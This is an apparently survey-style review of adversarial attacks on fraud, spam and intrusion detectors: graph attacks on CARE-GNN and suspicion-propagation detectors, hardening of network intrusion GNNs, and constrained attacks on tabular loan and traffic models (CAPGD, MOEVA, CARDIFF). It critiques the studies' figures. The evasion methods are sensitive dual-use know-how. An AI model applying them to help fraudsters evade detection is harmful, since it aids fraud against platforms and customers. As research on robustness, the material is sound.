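The attack almost doubled CARE-GNN's misses on Yelp but hardly affected it on insurance claims. The comparison was somewhat unfair to CARE-GNN, because Choi and colleagues merged all types of link into one, so the model couldn't filter each type separately.

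CARE-GNN's misses on Yelp rose only to 31.9% when the attacker used CARE-GNN itself as the surrogate. A better surrogate should not make an attack weaker, so the attacker's search probably failed. CARE-GNN either keeps a neighbor or drops it, and a hard threshold like this can hide useful gradients.

It is also doubtful whether a spammer could carry out the attack on Yelp. The budget allows up to about 84 links per fake review on average, and MonTi chooses each one individually, whereas a real review's links are determined by its product, rating, date and author.

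The fake nodes' features are less of an obstacle for attackers. On the news data, Choi and colleagues also tried giving fake nodes the features of random real articles. CARE-GNN still missed 78% of the fraudulent articles, up from 48% without an attack. GAGA, which aggregates neighbors in groups, missed only 26%, up from 22%.

Large gangs gained the most. On the news data, CARE-GNN's miss rate rose from 55.0% to 98.7% for gangs with more than 1,000 nodes, counting their direct neighbors, and from 48.0% to 58.7% for those with at most ten. Choi and colleagues conclude that large gangs are a particular threat, but the budget explains part of the difference, because it grows with gang size up to a limit and the smallest gangs could add only one fake node.

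### A game over revenue

A spammer earns money by changing a product's reputation, and some fake reviews do this much better than others. Dou, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Spammer Detection by Nash Reinforcement Learning*, therefore measure the damage in revenue. They take their formula from an earlier study of Yelp:

revenue = 1 + 0.035 · (R − R_all) + 0.036 · E

R is the product's average rating, R_all is the average over all products, and E is the product's average rating from elite reviewers, whose opinions carry more weight. The spammer's payoff is the increase in revenue from the fake reviews that the detector misses. If these reviews raise R from 3.5 to 4 and E from 3.5 to 4.5, the payoff is 0.0175 + 0.036, or about 5% of the baseline revenue.

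Measured by this payoff, a detector can fail even when it catches most of the spam. A platform has time to check only the most suspicious reviews, 1% of the total in these experiments. A spammer can keep the inspectors busy with obvious fakes from new accounts while a few elite accounts do most of the damage. For four of the five detectors tested, catching up to 80% of the fake reviews barely reduced the payoff.

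The paper's method, Nash-Detect, treats the problem as a game:

min over q of max over p of Σᵥ max( 0, payoff for product v )

The spammer sets the probability of using each of five strategies. Four post reviews from elite accounts, and the fifth opens a new account for every review. The defender sets the weights of five existing detectors. Four of the detectors use the graph, though none is a graph neural network. For example, Fraudar looks for unusually dense groups of accounts and products. Over 50 rounds, the spammer shifts toward the strategies that worked best, and the defender shifts toward the detectors that would have caught the most damaging reviews it missed. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own probabilities or weights.

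A single detector is easy to exploit. On the smallest dataset, Fraudar limited one strategy that used elite accounts to a total payoff of 1.4 over 30 products, compared with 4.9 under the other detectors. But a spammer who knew about Fraudar could switch to another strategy for elite accounts and get 4.9 again. New accounts never got more than 0.6.

The figure of 4.9 looks too high. It implies a payoff of 0.16 per product, which would require R and E to rise by about 4.6 stars in total. This is hardly possible if both are already at three or four stars. The calculation probably sets E to zero for products without elite reviews, so the first fake elite review counts as a jump of five stars. If so, the experiments exaggerate the advantage of elite accounts.

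Dou and colleagues then tested the learned weights on new accounts, with the same products and five strategies. On two of three Yelp datasets, spammers got a lower average payoff against the combination than against any single detector, but on the third, Fraudar alone did better. Dou and colleagues call this test "deployment", but it was a simulation. They also acknowledge that a real spammer may use a strategy the defender never trained against.

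### Fake accounts and the cost of a link

On a social network, a fraudster can link two of his own accounts at almost no cost, but to link one to a normal account he has to win over or hijack its owner. Wang and Gong (2019), in *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure*, include this difference in their attack. Their main target is an older kind of detector that spreads suspicion along links:

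score(u) = prior(u) + w · Σ score(v), summed over the neighbors v of u

The prior is 0.5 for accounts known to be fake, −0.5 for accounts known to be normal, and 0 for all others. The weight w is 0.01. The detector recalculates the scores until they settle, then flags every account with a positive score.

The attacker picks some fake accounts as targets and looks for changes that minimize

Σ C_uv (over all changed links) + λ · Σ score(u) (over all targets)

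where C_uv is the cost of adding or deleting the link between u and v. If the score of v stays fixed, a new link from a target to v lowers this total only if

−score(v) > C_uv / (λ · w)

In one scenario, changing a link between two fake accounts costs 1, a link to one of 100 hijacked accounts costs 10, and a link to any other normal account costs 100. Since λ is 10,000, a hijacked account is worth linking to if its score is below −0.1. Any other normal account must look ten times as trustworthy, with a score below −1.

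The table shows the percentage of 100 randomly chosen fake accounts that the detector missed when the attacker could change up to 20 links per account. Before the attack, the detector missed none. The simple rule deletes a target's links to other fake accounts, then uses any remaining changes to link the target to random normal accounts.

| Graph | Simple rule | Attack, equal costs | Attack, unequal costs |
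|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 39 | 78 | 60 |
| Enron emails | 67 | 100 | 89 |
| Epinions reviewers | 73 | 98 | 92 |
| Twitter | 40 | 85 | 82 |

Unequal costs weakened the attack but didn't stop it. On Facebook, the average change cost about 10, which suggests that most new links went to hijacked accounts. The costs are invented, so the experiment can't show whether such an attack would be worth the money.

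Only the Twitter graph, which has 21 million users, contains real fraudulent accounts, which Twitter had suspended. For the other graphs, Wang and Gong copied the normal nodes and their links, labeled the copies fake, and joined the two halves with 10,000 random links. The attack did about as well on Twitter as on the other graphs, which makes the results more credible.

An attacker who knew only 20% of the normal accounts and the links between them did nearly as well as one who knew them all. The choice of surrogate, the detector the attack is designed against, mattered more. In a test on Facebook with connected targets, Wang and Gong's attack made their own detector miss 94% of the targets and a GCN miss 54%. Nettack, designed for GCNs, made a GCN miss 64% but Wang and Gong's detector only 22%. An attacker would therefore benefit from knowing which kind of detector a platform uses.

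### Network traffic

Some traffic detectors cluster the graph, grouping nodes with similar connections, instead of using labels. In 2017, Yizheng Chen and colleagues published an attack on the clustering of DNS data, which record the domain names that computers look up. Their attack only adds to the graph, a realistic limit because an infected computer can look up extra names but can't erase earlier lookups from the defender's records.

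Galli, Venturi and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks*, place a similar limit on their attacker, who can open new connections from a hijacked computer inside a company network but can't see or edit the detector's data. The detector, a version of GraphSAGE, classifies connections as harmless or malicious.

To make the detector harder to evade, Galli and colleagues first train it normally. They then copy harmless connections from the training data, move both ends of each copy to computers with very few connections, and continue training with the copies included. Each copy keeps its duration, size and other traffic features, so only the graph changes.

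Hardening improved detection most for Menti, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). When the attacker added harmless connections to random computers, the original detector caught an average of 2.7% of malicious connections, and the hardened one caught 92.6%. Both caught all of them when there was no attack, so the averages must exclude that case. That leaves five attack sizes, and even the smallest must have cut the original detector's rate below 14%.

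Hardening had little effect on normal performance, but the gains under attack were smaller for many other threats, and no hardened detector caught everything.

Galli and colleagues also tested two attacks that the hardening had not imitated. In one, the hijacked computer opened malicious connections to random computers, and in the other, new computers joined the network. The hardened detectors generally did better against these too, but both attacks were weaker to begin with. Large numbers of malicious connections formed a pattern that made them easier to detect, and adding new computers had an effect only when there were more than 100.

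The tests did not include an attacker who knows about the hardening. Such an attacker could, for instance, avoid computers with few connections, since the training copies used those. Each detector also trained on the same threat it later had to find, so the results don't show how well hardening works against a new botnet.

### Evidence from deployed detectors

According to Wang and Gong, companies have used detectors that spread suspicion along links to find malware and fake accounts. But none of the five studies described in detail here, including theirs, documents an attack on a graph detector in use. The CARE-GNN study includes no attack, the other four simulate attacks on stored data, and none of the five uses payment data. The studies were not designed to collect real cases, so the number of documented cases remains unknown.

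The datasets can't fill this gap, because their labels mostly come from the platforms' own decisions. A spam review that got past Yelp's filter is labeled honest in the Yelp data, and a fake account that Twitter never suspended isn't labeled fraudulent in the Twitter data. The best-hidden fraud is therefore missing from the fraud examples, and a detector trained on these labels may even learn to treat it as normal.

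## What makes a change to a table row possible in the real world?

Feasibility constraints keep an attacker from changing a table row freely, just as a spammer can't choose a fake review's links one at a time. The attacker may have no control over some columns, others accept only certain values, and changing one may force a change in another. Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of attacks on tabular models and list feasibility as one of eight criteria for a practical attack. Others include the success rate, the amount of computing required, and whether the attacker takes defenses into account.

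### The rules for a loan row

A simplified loan request shows the main kinds of rule.

| Column | Value | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 41 | The applicant can't change it |
| Loan amount | 10,000 | Must be positive |
| Yearly interest | 12% | Must be positive |
| Term is 36 months | 1 | Exactly one of the two term columns is 1 |
| Term is 60 months | 0 | (same rule) |
| Monthly installment | 332.14 | Follows from amount, interest and term |
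| Open accounts | 5 | No more than total accounts |
| Total accounts | 9 | No fewer than open accounts |

An attack program can follow the rule for age by leaving that column unchanged. Dyrmishi and colleagues also treat a column as fixed if changing it would cost the attacker too much. Rules about types and ranges are fairly easy to follow too, since the program can round a number or move it to the nearest allowed value.

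The two term columns are a one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column and puts a 1 in the column that applies. An attack designed for images treats these columns as independent numbers. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) ran one such attack, HopSkipJump, on a model that classifies network traffic. The attack produced values as high as 247,739 in the connection-state columns, where only 0 and 1 are valid.

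Relations between columns are harder to respect. If L is the loan amount, r the monthly interest rate and T the number of months, the installment is

I = L · r · (1 + r)ᵀ / ( (1 + r)ᵀ − 1 )

At 12% a year, the monthly rate r is 0.01. Repaying 10,000 then costs 332.14 a month over 36 months, or 222.44 a month over 60. An attack that changes the term from 36 to 60 months but leaves the installment at 332.14 creates an impossible row, which a lender would notice by recalculating the installment. Sixty payments of 332.14 would repay about 14,930 at 12%, or 10,000 at about 31%.

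*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) writes every rule as an inequality, g(x) ≤ b. An equation like the installment formula becomes two inequalities that both hold only when the two sides of the equation are exactly equal. If an attack shifts every column slightly, the number of open accounts will usually stay below the total number of accounts, but the installment will almost never match its formula exactly.

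### A small language for constraints

Simonetto and colleagues define a grammar for writing such rules so that one attack program can work on many kinds of data:

ω := ω₁ ∧ ω₂ | ω₁ ∨ ω₂ | ψ₁ ≽ ψ₂ | f ∈ {ψ₁, …, ψₖ}

ψ := c | f | ψ₁ ⊕ ψ₂ | xᵢ

The vertical bars separate alternatives. A rule ω can join two rules with "and" or "or", compare two numbers, or require a column f to take one of several values. The symbol ≽ stands for any of <, ≤, =, ≠, ≥ and >. A number ψ can be a constant c, the new value of a column f, the original value xᵢ of a column, or the sum, difference, product or quotient of two numbers.

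Rules can refer to a row's original values, so the grammar can express what the attacker may change. The rule "age = original age" fixes a column, and "total accounts ≥ original total accounts" allows only increases. If-then rules are written with "or", so "if the protocol is UDP, the TCP flags are zero" becomes "the protocol is not UDP, or the TCP flags are zero". The grammar has no operator for exponents, so the installment formula needs one version for 36 months and another for 60, each with the power written out as repeated multiplication.

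An attack program can then measure how far a row is from satisfying each rule. For the row with the wrong installment, the gap is 332.14 − 222.44, or 109.70.

Not every published attack handles all these kinds of rules. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that the attacks' results range from loosely to fully realistic, so one attack may have a higher success rate than another only because it ignored more rules.

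### Where the rules come from

Simonetto and colleagues wrote their rules by analyzing each dataset. For the Lending Club loans, they found 94 limits on the range of a column, 19 columns that the applicant can't change, and 10 relations between columns. A dataset of botnet traffic had 324 unchangeable columns and 360 relations. Writing so many rules by hand takes expertise, and if the expert forgets one, impossible rows will get through.

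In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) learn rules from data with Valiant's algorithm. The algorithm starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes each one that a real row breaks. Suppose the data contain four combinations of protocol and service: TCP with SSH, TCP with DNS, UDP with DNS, and UDP with NTP. The algorithm deletes the rule "the protocol is UDP or the service is SSH" because TCP with DNS breaks it. It keeps the rule "the protocol is TCP, or the service is DNS or NTP", which excludes UDP with SSH.

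The algorithm found 5,330 rules in a network traffic dataset and 1,995 in a phishing website dataset. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of columns, so Sheatsley and colleagues first reduced the network data from 41 columns to 11 and the phishing data from 48 to 10. They also had to divide numeric columns into ranges, so the rules could only approximate an equation like the installment formula.

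Mined rules can be too strict, because a combination may be missing from the data by chance. When Sheatsley and colleagues mined only the training data, about 1.7% of the genuine test rows in the network data and 0.45% of those in the phishing data broke a rule. Other rules described only what attackers usually do. One captured how probe attacks in the network data spread their connections over many computers, a pattern an attacker could change. An evaluation that doesn't let attackers break such a rule will make the model look safer than it is.

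### A valid row may have no real action behind it

Suppose an attack lowers the interest rate in the loan row from 12% to 8% and the installment to 313.36. The new row satisfies the formula, but the lender sets the rate, so the applicant cannot produce this row.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, describe this gap in general terms. A function φ converts a real object z, such as an application or a computer program, into a row x. An attack on the row finds a change δ that fools the model. The attacker then needs an action T that changes the real object so that its row becomes x + δ. In most cases φ has no inverse that would give him this action, and what he gets is

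φ( T(z) ) = x + δ + η

where η contains the side effects. An applicant who wants to lower the debt in his row can pay off a credit card and close it. This also lowers his number of open accounts, and perhaps his savings. The model may respond well or badly to these extra changes, and the attacker often can't tell in advance.

Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for a real-world attack, which also apply to a loan application. The applicant must be able to make the change. He must still get the loan he needs, so asking for 500 doesn't help if he needs 10,000. The application must look believable to a loan officer, and the change must survive any automatic cleaning of the data, such as a cap on very high incomes.

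They also prove that a real attack requires a change that fools the model and respects the row's constraints, but that such a change isn't always enough. It is enough if the attacker knows how to carry out every change the constraints allow. That is roughly true of images, whose pixels an attacker can set one by one, but not of loan applications. A count of valid adversarial rows can therefore overstate what applicants could really do.

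Attackers can sometimes turn a change to a table row into a real-world change without much difficulty. Pierazzi and colleagues inserted working code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones, and evaded both a leading malware detector and a hardened version of it. Modifying each app took a few minutes on average.

Researchers often can't check whether an altered network attack would still work, because many network traffic datasets don't include the original packets. In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020) found that their attack program often changed the service to IRC, a chat system, because the training data linked IRC to harmless traffic. The resulting rows followed the protocol rules, but an attacker can't overload a web server by connecting to a chat service.

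### Do constraints protect the model?

Constraints can only reduce the number of rows an attacker can reach, so they never make the best possible attack stronger. It is less clear how much they weaken it, because the two studies by Sheatsley and colleagues, a year apart, reached opposite conclusions.

| | 2020 study | 2021 study |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained data | Two network datasets | One network dataset, one of phishing websites |
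| Rules | Which values occur with each protocol | Thousands of mined combinations |
| Main attack | Changes a few columns | Projected gradient descent, which can change all columns |
| When the attack applies the rules | At every step | In a repair at the end |
| Result | Over 95% success | Up to 82% of rows invalid before repair |
| Conclusion | Constraints don't make a model robust | Constraints add robustness |

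In the 2020 study, the attack made malicious traffic look harmless by changing about four of 123 encoded columns. It worked about as well as it did on two image datasets, which have no such rules. Sheatsley and colleagues then let the attacker control only a random selection of the 41 original columns. The success rate began to fall when the attacker controlled around 12 columns, but was still just under 50% with five. They used the rows that the model classified most confidently, which made the test harder in one respect. But the columns that a real attacker controls are not a random selection, and may be the ones that affect the model's output least.

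In the 2021 study, the repair could change at most a fifth of the columns, or about two. On the phishing data, repairing the rows restored up to 34% of the model's accuracy. Part of this gain came from the scoring, which counted a row as correctly classified if its repair failed. Repair failed on about 40% of the phishing rows generated by projected gradient descent, so a weak repair method made the model look more robust.

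The same study also tested an attack that changes one column at a time. After ten steps, at most 10% of its rows broke a rule, compared with nearly 60% for projected gradient descent, and the repair fixed almost all of them. The high share of invalid rows therefore reflects projected gradient descent more than the model. Some evidence suggests that the rules themselves helped, though. When Sheatsley and colleagues tried applying the mined rules at every step, some rows could move only within small, isolated regions.

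The two studies' results are compatible if constraints mainly stop attackers who ignore them until the end of the attack. The 2020 study is closer to a worst case because its attacker followed the constraints throughout, but its constraints were also much looser than the other study's.

Silva and colleagues found a similar difference on 1,000 rows of network traffic with four columns. HopSkipJump changed 81.8% of the model's predictions when it ignored the rules, but only 42.9% when a final step repaired its rows. A2PM, an attack designed for tables, changed 89.2% while keeping categories valid and using whole numbers where needed. They also scored the model's worst-case robustness from 0 to 100, giving invalid rows much less weight. The score was 73 using only the attacks that ignore the rules and 13 using those that respect them. They tested one model and did not check relations between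 columns.

### Filtering afterwards or building the rules in

*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the handling of constraints matters. It runs the same gradient attack on the same neural network, with the same budget, and varies only how the attacker handles constraints. The attacker can ignore them, discard invalid rows at the end, repair the row after every step, or make these repairs while also leaving certain columns untouched. The table shows how many predictions changed on valid rows, averaged over three runs.

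| Data | Discard at the end | Repair at every step | Repair, with fixed columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Online payments | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Simulated card payments | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

On the loan data, the attack never tried to get the installment right, so only discarding invalid rows would make the model look almost perfectly safe. By the stated sampling, the test set has about 26,800 loans, so 2,832 would be roughly a tenth of them if the attack covered them all.

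The repair at every step corrected only the installment, and about 27% of the changed predictions were on rows that broke another rule. Counting those rows, the attack changed about 2,830 predictions with or without fixed columns. The attacker therefore probably did better with columns such as the credit records fixed just because this prevented the attack from breaking the other rules.

Holding some columns fixed did protect the model on the online payments. Zeng and colleagues measure how well it ranks fraud above honest payments with the PR-AUC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. The PR-AUC was 0.433 without an attack, 0.079 under an attack with repairs, and 0.412 when the attacker also couldn't change columns such as internal risk features. On the loans, it fell from 0.308 to 0.105 whether or not the attack respected the rules. Zeng and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on how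 much the columns an attacker controls overlap with those the model relies on. This seems right, but the result then depends on the researchers' judgment of what an attacker controls.

The tests may exaggerate the protection. The budget lets each number move by at most 0.1, so in a one-hot group the original category's entry can fall only from 1 to 0.9, and the others can rise only to 0.1. The repair then sets the largest entry to 1, which always restores the original category. The attack with repairs could never change a category on either payment dataset, although a real fraudster might use a different type of card.

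The figures may exaggerate the danger because they count changed predictions in either direction. They can include honest customers whose rows the attack made look fraudulent, a change real customers have no reason to make.

Discarding invalid rows can also affect which model looks best. Under Square Attack, which needs no gradients, the neural network had the highest PR-AUC on online payments when the attacker ignored the rules. After filtering, XGBoost, a decision-tree model common in fraud detection, had the highest. But filtering left the neural network's score at 0.432, almost the same as without an attack, so the ranking after filtering may mostly reflect how accurate the models are when not under attack. Zeng and colleagues did not test XGBoost alone against an attack with the rules built in.

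Simonetto and colleagues tested tree models against such an attack. On the botnet data, their search for valid rows fooled a neural network every time but a random forest only 5.4% of the time, although both models had the same constraints. On the loan data, it fooled the neural network 97.5% of the time and the random forest 41.5% of the time.

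## How do attacks search for rows that satisfy the constraints?

An attack on a loan request has to fool the model and produce a row that could exist, and these goals often conflict. In the loan example, changing the term from 36 to 60 months might get the request accepted, but the old installment of 332.14 would then be 109.70 too high. An attack can penalize this gap, recompute the installment, or try many altered rows and keep those that satisfy the constraints. Many attacks combine these methods.

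### Turning rules into penalties

In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues translated each rule in their constraint grammar into a penalty, a number that is zero if the row obeys the rule and larger the further the row is from obeying it.

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a is at most b | a − b if a is larger, otherwise 0 |
| a equals b | The difference between a and b, without its sign |
| a is one of several values | The distance to the nearest of them |
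| Two rules joined by "and" | The sum of their penalties |
| Two rules joined by "or" | The smaller of their penalties |

Their attack, constrained projected gradient descent or C-PGD, subtracts the sum of the penalties from the loss that ordinary PGD tries to raise:

L′(x) = L(x, y) − Σ penalty(x, ω), summed over all rules ω

For the altered loan, lowering the installment would reduce the penalty. Raising the loan amount would also reduce it, because a larger loan would justify the old installment. The penalty measures only the size of the mismatch, so it doesn't determine which column should change.

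Some penalties also hinder the attack. Suppose the term is a single column that must be 36 or 60 months, and the attack starts at 36. At 47, the penalty is 11, the distance to 36, so its gradient pushes the term back toward 36. It pushes toward 60 only once the term passes 48. C-PGD therefore uses gradients only for convex penalties, which don't have separate minima like these, and handles the other rules with a repair step.

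### Recomputing the installment

The installment formula multiplies the amount by a function of the rate, which makes its penalty non-convex, so the formula needs a repair. After a gradient step, the repair calculates the installment from the new amount, rate and term, and replaces 332.14 with the result, 222.44. This works because those three values determine the installment exactly. A rule such as "open accounts are at most total accounts" allows many values, so the penalty has to enforce it.

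The order of the steps also matters. In the 2021 formula, C-PGD repairs the row and then moves it back within the budget, which can make the installment wrong again. In the 2024 formulas, the repair comes last, so the installment is correct, but the row may be outside the budget, in which case the attack has failed.

On the loan data, C-PGD found valid rows for 61.7% of requests and fooled the neural network on 22.0%, but it did both at once on only 9.85%. If the two outcomes were unrelated, they would have coincided on about 13.6%, so rows that fooled the model were less likely than others to be valid. On the botnet data, C-PGD produced no valid rows at all. Simonetto and colleagues attribute this to the 360 relations between columns, whose penalties conflict.

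Another approach is to run ordinary PGD first and then use a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of equations and inequalities. On the botnet data, the solver found a valid row every time, but none of these rows still fooled the model.

### What CAPGD adds

Simonetto and colleagues improved the gradient attack in 2024 and called the result CAPGD. It keeps the penalties and the repair but makes three changes.

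The first is an adaptive step size. C-PGD shrinks its steps on a fixed schedule, while CAPGD starts with a step size of twice the budget and halves it only when progress stalls. At each checkpoint, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the objective, or if the best value has not improved and the step size was not halved at the last checkpoint.

CAPGD also uses momentum. Each move is 75% the new gradient step and 25% the previous move, so the attack doesn't change direction abruptly. It runs twice, once from the original row and once from a random point within the budget, in case the first run gets stuck among invalid rows.

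Simonetto and colleagues tested the attack on five neural network designs for tabular data. They attacked only rows from the class an attacker would want to escape, such as phishing addresses and rejected loans, and counted an invalid row as a failed attack. The table shows robust accuracy in percent, averaged over the five models, when they removed one component of the attack at a time. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

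| Version | Phishing addresses | Loans | Intensive-care patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CAPGD | 34.3 | 18.3 | 47.3 |
| Without repair in each round | 34.3 | 30.3 | 47.3 |
| Without the start from the original row | 37.2 | 27.5 | 53.2 |
| Without the random start | 37.4 | 22.8 | 51.2 |
| Without adaptive steps | 47.9 | 23.2 | 63.3 |

Repair helped only on the loan dataset. The constraints on phishing addresses are inequalities and if-then rules, such as "the hostname cannot be longer than the whole address", so there is no formula for recomputing a column. The adaptive step mattered most on the other two datasets. Removing either starting point also halves the number of attempts, which may explain part of the drop in the attack's success. Simonetto and colleagues conclude that every component contributes, but they did not test CAPGD without momentum.

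CAPGD lowered accuracy by up to 81 points more than C-PGD, but the comparison probably exaggerates its advantage. C-PGD ran for only ten rounds, and its printed schedule starts with a step of a tenth of the allowed distance and divides the step by ten every round. If each step has the scheduled length, all ten together cover only about 11% of that distance. This would explain why C-PGD didn't fool any of the five loan models on any additional requests in 2024, although it had succeeded on almost 10% of requests in 2021.

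Neither attack had any effect on the botnet data.

### Searching without gradients

A random forest has no useful gradient, because its output stays constant over small changes to the input and then jumps. An attacker can compute gradients on a surrogate model instead. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* shows that large pretrained models for tables can serve as surrogates for attacks on random forests and XGBoost. MOEVA, the search that fooled random forests in the 2021 study, works without gradients, using only the model's score for each row it tries.

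MOEVA is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered rows and repeatedly combines and changes them. It tries to minimize three quantities:

- the model's probability for the class the attacker wants to escape
- the distance from the original row
- the sum of the constraint penalties

MOEVA starts with a population of copies of the original row. This worked better than random rows in preliminary tests, probably because the original already satisfies every rule. To make a new row, MOEVA takes a block of columns from one parent and the rest from another, then changes some values at random. It doesn't change fixed columns, and it keeps every value within its range. If the term comes from one parent and the installment from the other, the new row may violate the formula that links them and get a high penalty.

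MOEVA compares rows on each of the three quantities separately, so it needs no weights to balance them. Suppose row A has a probability of 0.4, a distance of 0.3 and no penalty, while row B has a probability of 0.6, a distance of 0.1 and no penalty. A is better at fooling the model and B is closer to the original, so neither is better overall. MOEVA ranks both above a third row with a probability of 0.6, a distance of 0.3 and a penalty of 0.2, because that row is worse than each of them on two quantities and better on none. When not all equally ranked rows fit into the next generation, MOEVA chooses a varied selection.

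MOEVA reached an 84% success rate against the undefended loan network after 12 generations. The usual setting is 100 generations with 100 new rows each, which takes about 10,000 queries to the model for one loan application. No applicant could submit that many applications, so a real attacker would need a copy of the model or a surrogate.

### Running the cheap attack first

Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs CAPGD on every row, then runs MOEVA on the rows where CAPGD failed. Across all the datasets and models, CAPGD succeeded on 477 rows where the other attacks failed, and MOEVA on 953. An earlier version, described in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), began with C-PGD, but Simonetto and colleagues later found that CAPGD succeeded on every row where C-PGD did.

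The table shows robust accuracy in percent and run time in seconds, both averaged over the five models.

| Dataset | No attack | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 93.4 | 34.3 (3 s) | 34.8 (95 s) | 27.6 (44 s) |
| Loans | 67.7 | 18.3 (3 s) | 18.4 (70 s) | 12.9 (37 s) |
| Botnet traffic | 95.9 | 95.9 (6 s) | 65.1 (113 s) | 65.1 (128 s) |
| Intensive-care patients | 76.5 | 47.3 (3 s) | 53.8 (61 s) | 45.2 (45 s) |

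On the phishing and loan data, the combined attack was stronger than MOEVA and took about half the time. On the botnet data, the gradient stage added to the run time without making the attack stronger.

CAA was the strongest attack, or tied for it, in all but one of the 20 combinations of dataset and model. The exception was a loan model, where BF* did 0.6 points better. BF* assigns a penalty to each change to a row, then searches for a series of changes with a low total penalty that fools the model. It was often far slower than CAA, taking almost three hours for one intensive-care model that CAA attacked in 25 seconds.

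The botnet results depend heavily on how long the search runs. One model's accuracy was 94.0% after 100 generations, 24.1% after 200 and 0.0% after 1,000. Average accuracy across the five models fell from 65.1% to 38.1% when MOEVA ran for 1,000 generations. Two models were still about 95% accurate, which could mean that they are robust or that the search was still too weak.

Larger distance limits also revealed failures in the search. A larger limit allows every change that a smaller one does, so the best possible attack can't get weaker as the limit grows. But when Simonetto and colleagues raised the limit from 1 to 5, the robust accuracy of one loan model rose from 38.5% to 48.9%, so CAA must have missed adversarial rows that it had found with the smaller limit.

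### Changing related columns together

A repair adjusts dependent columns after the attack has changed the others. Chernikova and Oprea's *FENCE* (2019) instead changes related columns in the same step. According to Simonetto and colleagues, FENCE picks the column with the largest gradient, changes that column and those related to it, and adjusts any that break a rule until the row is valid.

In network traffic, for example, a packet can hold at most 1,500 bytes, so the number of packets sent through a port limits the number of bytes. If an attack raises the bytes from 3,000 to 6,000, it must also raise the packets to at least four. Treating both columns as one family avoids creating a row with 6,000 bytes in two packets.

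Someone has to define the families and specify how their columns change together. Simonetto and colleagues found the published code too specific to botnet detection to use on other data. The method also needs gradients, so it can't attack a random forest directly.

### Using a generative model

A generative model learns what genuine rows look like, so an attack can use it to make an altered row more realistic. Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories*, do this with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from data. Their method, CARDIFF, alternates between a few PGD steps that try to fool the classifier and a few denoising steps that move the row back toward genuine ones. After each denoising step, it makes a correction:

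x_new = x_denoised − γ · ∇Φ / ‖∇Φ‖

Φ is the sum of the squared violations of six loan rules, and its gradient ∇Φ points in the direction that increases the violations fastest. A positive γ therefore moves the row toward obeying the rules. The size of γ depends mainly on how far the diffusion model's estimate of a clean row lies in that direction.

Dogoulis and colleagues tested four attacks on one loan dataset. A low figure is better for the attacker in both columns.

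| Attack | Robust accuracy (%) | Constraint violation Φ |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.6 | 29.9 |
| C-PGD | 51.4 | 14.3 |
| CAPGD | 30.8 | 157.8 |
| CARDIFF | 39.8 | 1.8 |

CARDIFF came closest to satisfying the rules, and CAPGD fooled the model most often. CAPGD's violation is more than five times that of PGD, which is surprising because CAPGD repairs its rows and PGD ignores the rules. A few very bad rows could account for much of the violation, since Φ squares each one. Alternatively, the repair may not have covered all six rules.

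A lender who checks the installment will reject a row even if it is only slightly wrong. Dogoulis and colleagues don't report how many rows satisfied every rule, or whether the accuracy figures count invalid rows as failed attacks, so the results show smaller violations but not a higher rate of valid attacks. Correcting the installment at the end might remove the remaining violation of that rule, but it could also change the model's prediction.

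The correction works only for rules with a usable gradient. Dogoulis and colleagues note that discontinuous or logical rules would first need smoothing, which adds errors. The method also needs to start near genuine data. In a two-dimensional example, it got stuck at the wrong minimum when it started too far away.

They point out that other generative models build the rules into the network, so every generated row is valid. However, those designs need special training and often handle only linear or convex rules, which would exclude the installment formula.

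### Mining the rules and repairing with a solver

The penalty and repair methods described so far use handwritten rules. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) instead mines rules from the data with FastADC, database software that finds denial constraints. Each denial constraint lists comparisons between two rows that can't all be true at once. For loans, one such constraint could be that a loan can't have a higher installment than another if its amount and rate are no higher and its term is no shorter.

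Comparing the altered loan with a real one can then expose the error. Suppose the real loan is for 12,000 at 13% over 60 months, with an installment of 273.04. The altered loan is smaller and has a lower interest rate and the same term, so its higher installment of 332.14 breaks the rule. An installment of 250 would also be wrong, but this comparison wouldn't catch it. Comparisons with more loans would narrow the range of accepted values.

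FastADC allows exceptions to a rule, up to 1% in these experiments, so one faulty record doesn't eliminate a useful rule. To test the mined rules, Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how many genuine rows the rules accepted. They also made impossible rows by breaking four known rules, and measured how many of those the mined rules rejected. The table shows the results for a dataset of bank customers. Valiant's algorithm is the method Sheatsley and colleagues used in 2021.

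| Mined rules | Number of rules | Genuine rows accepted | Impossible rows rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's algorithm | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| Denial constraints, small set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Denial constraints, chosen set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints, large set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

The rules from Valiant's algorithm accept more than nine in ten impossible rows. Other settings might do better, but they would take too long to run. CaFA's chosen set is a compromise that rejects 11.7% of rows from genuine customers and accepts a quarter of the impossible ones.

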